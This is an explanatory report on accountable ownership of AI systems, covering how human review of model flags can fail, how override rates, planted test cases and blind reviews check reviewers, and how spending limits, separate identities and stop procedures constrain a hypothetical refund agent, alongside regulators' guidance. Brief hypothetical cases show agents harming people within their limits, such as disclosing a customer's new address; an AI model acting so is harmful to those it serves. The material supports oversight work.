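Financial regulators also warned in May that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead. The warning came from executives of the Bank of England and an international body, which is named as the Financial Stability Board in one version of the article and as IOSCO, the organisation of securities regulators, in another.

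In a June consultation report, the FSB, which coordinates financial rules among major economies, lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can undermine oversight. Firms had raised the problem of scale with the Bank of England in February, according to *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

The regulators' advice suits a bank whose staff generate thousands of drafts and summaries a day, most of them harmless even if slightly wrong. It is less helpful for decisions that stop someone's income, where Article 22 may require a person to consider the individual case. Those decisions still need someone responsible for the process that gives the reviewer enough time and evidence.

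### Time for each case

The owner can use simple arithmetic to check one of the five conditions, that reviewers have enough time, before looking at any decisions. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the 800 monthly flags takes about 267 hours. The agency's ten caseworkers can do this if each has about 27 hours a month for it.

Suppose cuts leave one reviewer with 100 hours to close all 800 cases, or 7.5 minutes per case. A manager may still truthfully report that a human reviews every flag. But if reading the file and comparing it with tax records takes 12 minutes, the reviewer must skip part of the work in a typical case.

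With 100 hours, the agency can properly review 300 flags. If the owner can neither find more reviewers nor raise the cut-off, some flagged claims will go unreviewed. The owner should insist that an unreviewed flag has no effect, so that payment continues until a reviewer decides otherwise. This costs the agency money when it is short of staff, but stopping payments automatically would leave families without their payments and without the human decision that Article 22 may require.

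The limit needs to hold on busy days as well as on average. Caseworkers who can review 40 flags a day should not have to review 80 because the model flagged more cases than usual. The software could stop sending them cases at 40 and alert the owner to the backlog.

### Override rates

Suppose reviewers reject 80 of the 800 flags, an override rate of 10%. Only 300 of the flags are right, so 500 are wrong. The reviewers have caught at most 80 of the wrong flags and upheld at least 420.

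In general, the number of wrong flags upheld is at least the total number upheld minus the number of flags that are right. The owner can calculate this minimum without reopening any files, but needs to know how many flags are right from a source other than the reviewers. If the agency counted every upheld flag as correct, it would calculate the model's precision as 720 out of 800, or 90%. Careless review would make the model's precision look more than twice as high as it is, and retraining the model on those decisions would reinforce its mistakes.

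Perfect reviewers would override 500 of the 800 flags, or 62.5%, but matching that rate doesn't prove that reviewers are good. A reviewer who overrode 500 flags at random would uphold about 188 wrong flags and clear about 188 improper claims. The right rate also depends on the model's precision. If the supplier improves precision to 60%, careful reviewers should override only 40% of flags, and a manager who sees only the drop might wrongly accuse them of becoming lax.

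Comparing reviewers' override rates is more useful than judging one rate alone, provided that the software assigns cases at random. If some caseworkers get the difficult cases or a particular district, their rates may differ for good reasons. With random assignment, a careful caseworker with 80 flags would override about 50, and chance would usually keep the number between 41 and 59. Someone should talk to a caseworker who overrides only eight, though the reason may be fear of criticism or a misunderstood rule rather than laziness.

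Staff can easily manipulate an override rate once it becomes a target. If they learn that managers want them to override at least 50% of flags, they can reject the ones that take the least effort to reject. The owner should therefore use the rate to choose which decisions to inspect, and not set it as a target for staff.

### Planted cases, blind reviews and time records

A planted test case is a claim with a known answer that the owner slips into the normal queue. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. At the agency, a test case might be an old claim with the names changed and a wrong flag added. The software must intercept the reviewer's decision on the test case so that no real claimant loses money.

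Testing each caseworker on ten wrongly flagged cases gives a fairly clear result. If the pass mark is eight, a caseworker who normally catches 90% of wrong flags has about a 93% chance of passing, while one who catches half has about a 5% chance. Testing all ten caseworkers takes about 33 hours, so a quarterly test takes up about 4% of their review time.

Test cases need to include some correct flags, or a caseworker who overrides everything would get full marks. Staff may recognise recycled claims and warn each other, especially if the test files have old dates or tidy paperwork. The results also cover only the kinds of mistake the owner thought of. Test cases written in January would probably not have included weekly incomes entered in a monthly field.

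Blind second review reveals mistakes that nobody introduced deliberately. A second caseworker decides a random sample of real cases without knowing the first decision, and an experienced colleague settles any disagreement. Reviewing forty cases a month takes about 13 hours, and those cases would contain about 25 wrong flags. Mixing in unflagged claims also keeps the second reviewer from knowing which cases the model flagged.

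High agreement between two reviewers can be weak evidence of careful review. If both uphold 90% of flags without reading the files, they will agree about 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance figure. If the reviewers actually agree on 85% of cases, kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor.

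Both reviewers can also be wrong for the same reason. In February, a second caseworker with the same screen would have seen the same income mismatch and agreed to stop the payment. For a few cases each month, the second reviewer should therefore collect fresh evidence, for instance by asking the claimant for a payslip. Colleagues may also be reluctant to contradict each other if they can guess whose case it was, so a reviewer from another office is better.

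The software can log when a caseworker opened the file, which documents they viewed and when they decided. A caseworker who closes 80 files in 90 seconds each without opening the tax record has not reviewed them properly. But the logs are better evidence of a poor review than of a good one. A file can stay open during lunch, and an experienced caseworker may need only three minutes to see that a flag is absurd. If managers set a minimum time, staff can leave the file on the screen until it has passed. Records of which documents the caseworker opened are harder to fake, though a caseworker can open a document without reading it.

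These checks are most informative together. An override rate of 10%, a median time of two minutes and a score of three out of ten on planted cases would leave little doubt that the review is failing. The owner should then examine working conditions before disciplining caseworkers, because discipline does not fix a lack of time if reviewers have only 7.5 minutes.

An owner who wants accurate test results has to keep them out of staff appraisals as far as possible, because caseworkers who expect punishment for missing a test case will look for ways to spot the tests. Managers should still deal with serious or repeated carelessness, but the owner should use most of the results for training, including examples of the mistakes caseworkers missed.

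### Every case, a sample or appeals

Reviewing every flag is expensive, so managers may propose checking a sample or waiting for people to appeal. The table compares five arrangements under invented assumptions. It assumes that a 20-minute review catches 80% of wrong flags, that a 7.5-minute review catches 40%, and that reviewers never clear an improper claim by mistake. Except in the fourth row, a flag stops the payment unless a reviewer clears it. One in five people appeal when their payment is stopped, and 90% of the appeals that should succeed do succeed.

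| Arrangement | Hours a month | Households wrongly left without money |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag, 20 minutes each | 267 | 100 |
| Every flag, 7.5 minutes each | 100 | 300 |
| Random 300 flags, 20 minutes each | 100 | 350 |
| Random 300 flags, 20 minutes each; the others lapse | 100 | 38 |
| Appeals only, 20 minutes each | 53 | 410, after the appeals |

With the same 100 hours of review, the result depends far more on what happens to unreviewed flags than on how the reviewers divide their time. Letting the other 500 flags lapse protects most of the households but lets through about 188 improper claims, which would cost about €131,000 at €700 each. Reviewing the 300 highest-scoring flags instead of a random 300 would probably reduce that loss. If unreviewed flags stop payments, a hurried review of every flag does slightly better than a thorough review of a sample, but this depends on the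 assumption that a hurried reviewer still catches 40% of the wrong flags. At 20%, the hurried review would leave 400 households without money, and the sample would do better.

Reviewing only a sample works well for measuring quality and for outputs that do little harm individually, such as internal summaries or most chatbot answers, but it cannot protect people whose cases are not sampled. When someone can lose a home or an income because of a decision, a person should review every case before the decision takes effect, and the agency should use the sample to check the reviewers.

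Some organisations send reviewers only selected outputs, usually those the system is least confident about. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on appointing competent people. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not test the reviewers. A system can also be confidently wrong, as it probably would be about a claimant who seemed to be hiding three quarters of their pay. An owner who selects outputs this way should also send reviewers a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

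Appeals find mistakes that every internal check misses, because the claimant knows things that are not in the file. But the person harmed by the mistake has to do the work, and the money may arrive weeks late. People who are ill, do not speak the language well or assume the computer is right are less likely to appeal, so the agency will correct fewer of the mistakes that affect them. The owner can partly make up for this by using each successful appeal to look for similar mistakes. If a claimant wins because the model misread income from a lodger, staff should search for other recent flags with lodger income and reopen those cases without waiting for complaints.

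## Owners of AI agents

At the benefits agency, a wrong flag does little harm until a caseworker acts on it. An AI agent acts through other software, so it can send a payment or delete a record before anyone has looked at its work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses its own steps. An agent that can only read files may leak what it reads, but it cannot change anything, however much autonomy it has.

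A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle 3,000 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the complaint, finds the order, checks the delivery record, looks up the refund rules, chooses an amount, pays the customer, updates the accounts and sends a confirmation. The shop bought the agent from a supplier, and the shop's head of customer service is the agent's accountable owner.

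### What changes when a system acts

Small error rates add up over many steps. If the agent gets each of the eight steps right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it handles about 92% of requests without a mistake and makes at least one mistake in about 230 requests a day. IMDA warns that mistakes can also spread. An agent that finds the wrong order will check the wrong delivery record and then apply the correct rules to the wrong purchase.

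The quickest way to give the agent the access it needs to other systems is to lend it an employee's login. With the service manager's login, the agent could do everything the manager can, including changing prices. The shop's records would also list the agent's refunds under the manager's name, so nobody could tell from them which refunds the manager had paid.

Some of the agent's actions are also hard to undo. Staff can correct a wrong entry in the accounts, but they would have to ask the customer to return a wrong refund, and they cannot recall an email.

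### Why approving every step fails

The shop's agent takes eight steps for each of 3,000 daily requests, or 24,000 steps a day. At 20 seconds each, approving them all would take about 133 hours. Two full-time reviewers would have just over two seconds per step, and hurried reviewers are likely to accept whatever the system proposes. The shop could hire 18 reviewers instead, but it would then lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

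More reviewers would still miss some problems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings one at a time, each for a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone who approved each refusal separately would see nothing wrong. The shop's agent could similarly refuse refunds to people who send no photograph of the damage. Each refusal would follow the rules, but together they might mostly affect customers who find it hard to take and upload a picture.

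Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to do most of the oversight before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, that person writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what should guide it when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, the person looks for patterns across many actions and revises the document. While the agent is working, people step in only in the situations the document specifies. The argument is philosophical and doesn't test whether such owners catch more mistakes, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the paperwork can create an illusion of control.

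### Setting limits for the refund agent

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and it counts making payments and sending communications among the irreversible ones. Applied literally, this would cover every refund the shop's agent issues. Elsewhere, IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more practical here. The owner can ask whether the shop could correct a mistake at a price it is willing to pay. A wrong €30 refund costs the shop €30, but wrongly reporting a customer for fraud may do harm that the shop can't repair with money.

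In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, sorted an agent's work in this way. It scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of them. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports the money saved but not how often the agent was wrong.

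At the shop, the owner lets the agent pay refunds of up to €150 without human review. If 150 requests a day are for more than that, and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 12.5 hours a day, which two reviewers can manage.

A limit on each refund does not cap the total. If the 2,850 smaller refunds average €40, they cost €114,000 a day, or about €4,750 an hour if they arrive evenly around the clock. A fault that paid each of these customers €150 would cost €427,500 in a day without breaking the limit. A second limit of €10,000 in any 60 minutes would halt the agent within half an hour of the fault starting. Because shops have busy periods, the owner should check the highest normal hourly total before setting this second limit.

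These limits protect the shop's money but do nothing for customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because an agent could refuse everybody without exceeding any limit. Refused customers therefore need a way to reach a person, and staff should check a random sample of refusals, as the benefits agency checks unflagged claims.

The table gives each decision to one party. The owner still answers for whether the technical team and the supplier do their parts.

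| Decision | Who makes it | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Owner | Read orders, refund the original card and write to the customer; never change prices or close accounts |
| How much it may spend | Owner | €150 a refund and €10,000 in any 60 minutes |
| When a person must approve | Owner | Refunds over €150 and any report of fraud |
| When to stop and restart it | Owner | Duty staff may also stop it, but only the owner may restart it |
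| How to enforce the limits | Technical team | The payment software rejects any refund over a limit |
| How to set up its identity and access | Technical team | A separate account that can see orders but not full card numbers |
| How to record its activity | Technical team | Every step, amount, approval and rejected request |
| How to test and repair the model | Supplier | Test results and 30 days' notice before each new version |

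IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software over written instructions to the agent. An agent may not follow an instruction to refund no more than €150, but payment software can reject any larger refund it attempts. The technical team should record rejected requests, because a sudden increase may be the first sign of a fault.

IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, listing all identities centrally, and keeping an agent's permissions within those of the person who grants them. It advises organisations to tie each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. An investigator may therefore find only another agent or a whole department listed instead of a named owner, so the shop should record the owner's name beside each identity. A separate identity also lets technical staff cancel the agent's access without locking out an employee.

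Staff should rehearse stopping the agent. It handles about two requests a minute, so if the stop takes ten minutes to work, about 20 more refunds may go out. A rehearsal also shows what happens to half-finished requests. Some customers may have their money but no confirmation, and staff will need a list of them. Staff will also need a way to handle new requests by hand. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the agent cannot reach a reviewer, so a large refund would wait until someone is available.

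### Chains of agents

Agents can also conflict with each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Suppose a shop's head of service owns the first agent and its head of finance owns the second, which blocks refunds over €100. The first agent promises a customer €120, but the second blocks the refund. Both owners can show that their agent kept to its limits, but neither is clearly accountable for the broken promise.

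The simplest remedy is to make one of the owners responsible for the whole refund, from complaint to payment, with the power to settle conflicts between the two sets of rules. That owner should have both agents tested together before launch and whenever either changes. IMDA warns that testing each agent alone may not predict how the two behave together.

An owner has less control when one of the agents belongs to another company. If a delivery firm's agent wrongly reports a parcel as lost, the shop's agent may refund an order that arrived, and the shop cannot inspect the delivery firm's system. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default prevents agents built into suppliers' products from operating outside them. The shop could similarly require the delivery agent's report to be checked before its own agent issues a refund.

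### What regulators expect

Singapore launched the first version of its governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

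The current version, from May, includes a case study with a role similar to that of the accountable owner. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use and suitable human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, and the unit that built the system monitors changes to the model. An owner in this position should ask to see the monitoring results, since the builders are partly checking their own work.

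Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress. Senior managers can't do this for dozens of agents without someone who knows each one well.

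The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. According to Albu, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what its user has consented to, and what it may do. At a bank, a customer's agent might accept €20 to settle a complaint worth €200. The owner of the bank's agent should therefore decide in advance which settlements the customer must confirm in person.

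The FCA's guidance gives consumers a choice much like the owner's. They can approve each transaction or let an agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). In *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that the FCA has also outlined good and poor practice for firms and called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

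The Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance, SR 26-2, because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management and governance practices. If a bank's agent checks a conventional fraud score before paying a refund, the guidance therefore covers the score but not the agent. The OCC's promised request for information could help close this gap.

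### How many agents have an owner

Surveys show more about how firms use agents than about who owns them. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. Some 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments, or planned to within a year, so a refund agent would still be unusual at a British bank.

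Of the 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. These figures cover AI in general. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms in the regulators' previous survey had a person accountable for their AI framework, but most split accountability between three or more people or bodies. The figures cited here from the two surveys do not show how many agents have one named owner.

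Estimates of how many firms use autonomous agents vary widely. In the British survey, only 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. But a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two surveys probably used different definitions of autonomy. An owner can avoid this confusion by recording which actions an agent may take without approval.

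### An action nobody foresaw

Suppose a customer reports a faulty kettle and gives the shop a new address to collect it from. The agent refunds €35, arranges the collection and emails a confirmation containing the new address to the account on file. The customer has just left a violent partner, who still reads that account. The agent stayed within every limit, but no earlier case had revealed the danger, and neither the owner nor the supplier had thought of it.

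On many philosophical accounts, people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. Nobody would be responsible for this disclosure on those accounts, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues try to close the gap with "strict moral answerability", under which the person who sets an agent's terms owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against. They owe it even if they were not at fault, but blame is appropriate only if they can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

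The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply, following earlier work by Kiener, that an opportunity to take precautions is enough. The shop's owner had no chance to stop this email, but before launch and at every review since, the owner could have taken precautions against disclosing personal details.

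This gives the customer someone to question. The owner could explain why confirmations went to the address on file, show that earlier reviews had found no similar case, and admit that the rules should have kept new addresses out of emails. The owner would then be offering an excuse, conceding a fault in the rules but giving a reason not to be blamed for it. If the owner had ignored an earlier complaint about the same risk, the excuse would fail. The owner should also change the rules and find out whether the agent has exposed anyone else.

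Whether the owner is answerable depends heavily on how broadly the harm is described. Any head of customer service should guard against sending personal details to the wrong person, but few would have listed the risk of helping a violent partner find someone. A broad description makes the owner answerable for almost any accident, while a very narrow one again leaves harms for which no one is answerable. Putting the owner's duties in writing settles much of this in advance.

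The supplier may also owe the customer an explanation, for instance if its software ignored a rule against including addresses. Baum and colleagues argue that each party can be fully answerable, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide between them. They treat compensation as a separate question, so the customer might receive only an explanation, even after having to move again.

Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It omits cases where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or an institution is in charge. The shop's owner is an employee whose budget and powers come from the company, so the account needs to be extended to cover this case. If a director had refused to pay for a privacy check that would have caught the address, it would be unfair to make the owner alone answer to the customer.

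## Should one named person answer for the system?

Even if a director shares the blame for a failure, the organisation still has to choose between naming one owner and spreading the duties among several people. The case for one owner has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When many people share responsibility for a system, some of its problems belong to nobody.
2. A named person has a reason to look for problems.
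3. That person can get problems fixed.
4. So naming one person leads to better results for the people the system affects.

These premises are not quite enough to support the conclusion. The benefits of naming someone must outweigh the drawbacks, such as extra paperwork and the risk of blaming the wrong person. The premises may also hold in one organisation and fail in another, since some owners have far more power than others.

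### Problems that belong to nobody

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. At the benefits agency, the unfair flags for people in shared housing came from inspectors' old habits, the developer's choice of training cases and a manager's choice of cut-off. None of these people meant to treat shared households differently.

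An experiment suggests that people are less likely to act on a duty when they share it with others. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too.

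These figures support the first premise less than they seem to. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. Five less attentive colleagues might therefore notice a fault about as often as one attentive owner. Naming an owner probably helps more after someone notices a fault, because staff know where to send a warning and the owner has to answer it. An unwilling recipient can still ignore the warning, as happened with Robodebt.

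The problem of many hands is also an objection to naming one owner. If a dozen people contributed to a fault, making one of them answer for it looks like a convenient fiction. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, rather than assign responsibility simply to whoever is in charge or only to the group. Naming an accountable owner is compatible with this, because the owner's job is to explain the fault and get it corrected, while the developer or the manager can still be blamed for causing it. The arrangement becomes unfair when an organisation identifies the owner and investigates no further.

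In *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, Minard and Mellendorf (2026) argue that distributed accountability is "the only workable model". Both work for Crowe, an accounting and consulting firm that sells help with AI governance. In their example, customer service deploys a chatbot, data scientists train it, engineers monitor it and the compliance team governs it. When it fails, they say, the cause is usually a handoff that everyone assumed was someone else's responsibility. They would therefore make the business unit accountable for performance and appropriate use, the technology team for testing and drift, the legal or compliance team for fairness reviews and impact assessments, and the risk team for tracking incidents.

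Their evidence is professional experience and comments from a webinar with financial services leaders. One comment was "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk", which is a better argument for naming an owner than against it. They mainly oppose having a single owner for all of an organisation's AI risk, and are probably right, because nobody could know every system well enough. For everyday work they recommend "AI stewards" in business units, who are close to accountable owners because they approve uses, enforce limits and own the outcomes.

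The remaining disagreement is about decisions that involve more than one team. Suppose the agency's technical team sees 200 flags in a day instead of 40 and wants to suspend the model. The business unit, which is responsible for the savings, wants to wait until the compliance team has assessed the claims. All three teams are doing the jobs that Minard and Mellendorf would give them, but payments keep stopping while they talk. Minard and Mellendorf also want organisations to decide in advance who can stop what. If the agency names one person who can suspend this model, it has nearly named an owner.

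### A reason to look

The second premise has some experimental support. In a 2000 study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people did a simulated flying task with help from a computer. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to be misled by the computer's mistakes. But the task was short and artificial, whereas an owner has to stay attentive through months of normal figures.

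Being accountable can also give people a reason to appear competent rather than look for faults. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it, so an owner who approved the launch may find reasons to discount a bad figure. An agency can reduce this risk by sending the monitoring results to a second person at the same time, or by choosing an owner who did not approve the launch.

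Fear of blame also produces defensive paperwork. Suppose the owner could spare 100 people a month a mistaken fraud check by raising the cut-off slightly, but waits three months for a legal opinion whose only purpose is to protect the owner. During that time, 300 people go through checks that the owner could have prevented.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes senior people in financial firms personally accountable, has drawn similar complaints. Respondents quoted in the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation* (2025) saw value in direct accountability but complained about friction and administrative cost. According to the *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, ministers and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability robust. Firms that pay for the paperwork have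 an interest in saying there is too much of it, and their complaints do not show which documents are useless. A fair test of a document is whether anyone might decide differently after reading it. A note explaining why the owner moved the cut-off would pass, because a successor could check the reasoning.

An owner who fears blame may prefer not to look for faults, since a fault they knew about is harder to excuse. Rules that base blame only on what the owner knew encourage this. A duty to take reasonable steps to find faults removes most of that incentive, because failing to check breaches the duty.

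### Blame without control

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and this person protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The operators and pilots attracted much of the blame, although the technology had shaped what they could see and do.

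A junior project manager is in a similar position if an agency names them as owner but gives them no budget and no power to pause the model. After a scandal, the agency can easily dismiss this person and leave everything else as it was. Such an appointment may be worse than none, because colleagues may stop watching a system that seems to have an owner.

The best reply is to match authority to duty. Before anyone accepts the role, the organisation can list what each duty requires and who answers if the owner does not get it. At the benefits agency, the list might look like this:

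| Duty | What the owner needs | Who answers if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model | Access to scores and outcomes, and an analyst's time | The manager who controls the analyst |
| Keep human review meaningful | A say over caseworkers' targets | The head of operations |
| Stop harm quickly | Power to suspend, with an agreed limit on losses | Whoever has that power instead |
| Get the model repaired | Contract rights against the supplier | The manager who agreed the contract |

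A deeper objection is the responsibility gap that arose with the refund agent. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this gap in 2004 for learning machines, whose behavior their makers and operators cannot always predict or control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face the gap.

AI agents make the problem worse. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI*, the further a person's decision is from the output, the harder it is to assign responsibility to that person. Some people have suggested treating the AI itself as a legal entity that bears responsibility. But this would do little for an injured customer unless the AI had money to pay compensation, and it would give no employee a new reason to monitor the AI.

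Matthias's argument is much stronger for single outputs than for patterns. The benefits agency could not have predicted the score of a particular claim, but anyone with the results of the fraud checks could work out that five in eight flags are wrong. The owner can then change the cut-off or stop using the scores. Many models also don't learn between updates, so somebody decides when their behaviour changes. The responsibility gap is wider for an agent that meets situations nobody has considered, but its owner can still take precautions, such as keeping new addresses out of confirmation emails.

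Some harm will occur that no reasonable owner could have prevented, and the people harmed may still deserve compensation. English law can provide it without anyone being personally at fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. In its view, as described in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable for harm from a fault in the tool, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The patient could claim without identifying an employee at fault, and the trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

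If only the organisation is liable, it can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Suppose a shortcut earns a bank £3 million and carries a one in ten chance of a £10 million fine. The expected fine is only £1 million, so the bank can expect to gain £2 million. Personal consequences for the people who approve the shortcut can change that calculation.

### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The British regime is a useful test because it adds personal consequences that most accountable owners do not face. Parliament legislated for it after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime took effect for banks in March 2016, for insurers in December 2018 and for most other regulated financial firms a year later.

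Regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the manager answers for. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, which helps reveal gaps.

If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. They must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The government dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove they had taken those steps. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that conduct rules also require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their business is under effective control and complies with regulation.

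The sanctions include fines, public censure, limits on what a manager may do and a ban from working in the industry. A firm may not pay an employee's FCA fine. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail also commits a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The case of TSB, a British bank, is probably the most useful precedent for AI, although it concerned an ordinary computer system. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. An AI system's owner who accepts a supplier's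 test results without questioning them runs a similar risk.

The regime only partly fits the accountable owner of one system. At a bank, the owner of a credit model might be an analyst who reports, through several layers, to a senior manager in charge of lending. The conduct rules cover most employees, but only the senior manager has the special duty for a whole business area. The senior manager often decides whether the owner gets the staff and money to do the job, so personal consequences for the senior manager may help the owner too.

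### Applying "reasonable steps" to AI

The FCA and the PRA have rejected the idea of a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall first on the chief operations officer, who usually answers for technology, and the chief risk officer, who usually answers for risk controls. But a manager in charge of insurance claims is responsible for how customers' claims turn out, and Addleshaw Goddard thinks that manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the technology department.

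Addleshaw Goddard gives an example of how hard it is to judge "reasonable steps". A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and puts imperfect safeguards in place. Customers now wait two days for a decision instead of a month. In 95% of cases the decision is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but accepts that the point is arguable.

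The example covers only the approval, but the manager's conduct after launch may matter more. If the tool fails in 5% of cases and staff check 100 cases at random, the chance that the sample contains no failures is about 0.6%. A manager who arranged such a check in the first week and paused the tool when staff found failures would have a good defence, but one who let the failures continue for six months would not, even if the approval was sensible. This assumes that staff can recognise a failure, which is harder when the tool's reasoning is opaque.

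The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) concluded that regulators were not doing enough about AI risks. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that may cause harm. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and it also appears to have heard that worry about personal liability might be holding back adoption. That worry does harm if it leads managers to reject useful tools, but personal liability is meant to deter them from using tools they can't control.

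Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes the regulators' replies in April. The Bank of England denied taking a "wait and see" approach. The FCA pointed to its 2024 update on AI, which set out how the existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, apply.

In July the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a longer study by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. It drew on responses from firms and consumer groups, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and international comparisons. It describes a range of human roles, from an "Operator" who uses AI as a tool to an "Observer" who watches results while the AI acts within preset limits. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that Mills considered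 the Senior Managers Regime robust while people act as operators, collaborators or consultants, but expected more difficulty as firms delegate more to AI.

Part of the difficulty is evidence. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) summarises the Review's concern that opaque decisions and drift could make it harder for regulators to identify the person responsible in practice. Senior managers could also find it harder to show that they had "meaningful human control". A register naming an owner for every system would help regulators identify that person. To show control, a manager would also need monitoring results and a record of what people did in response.

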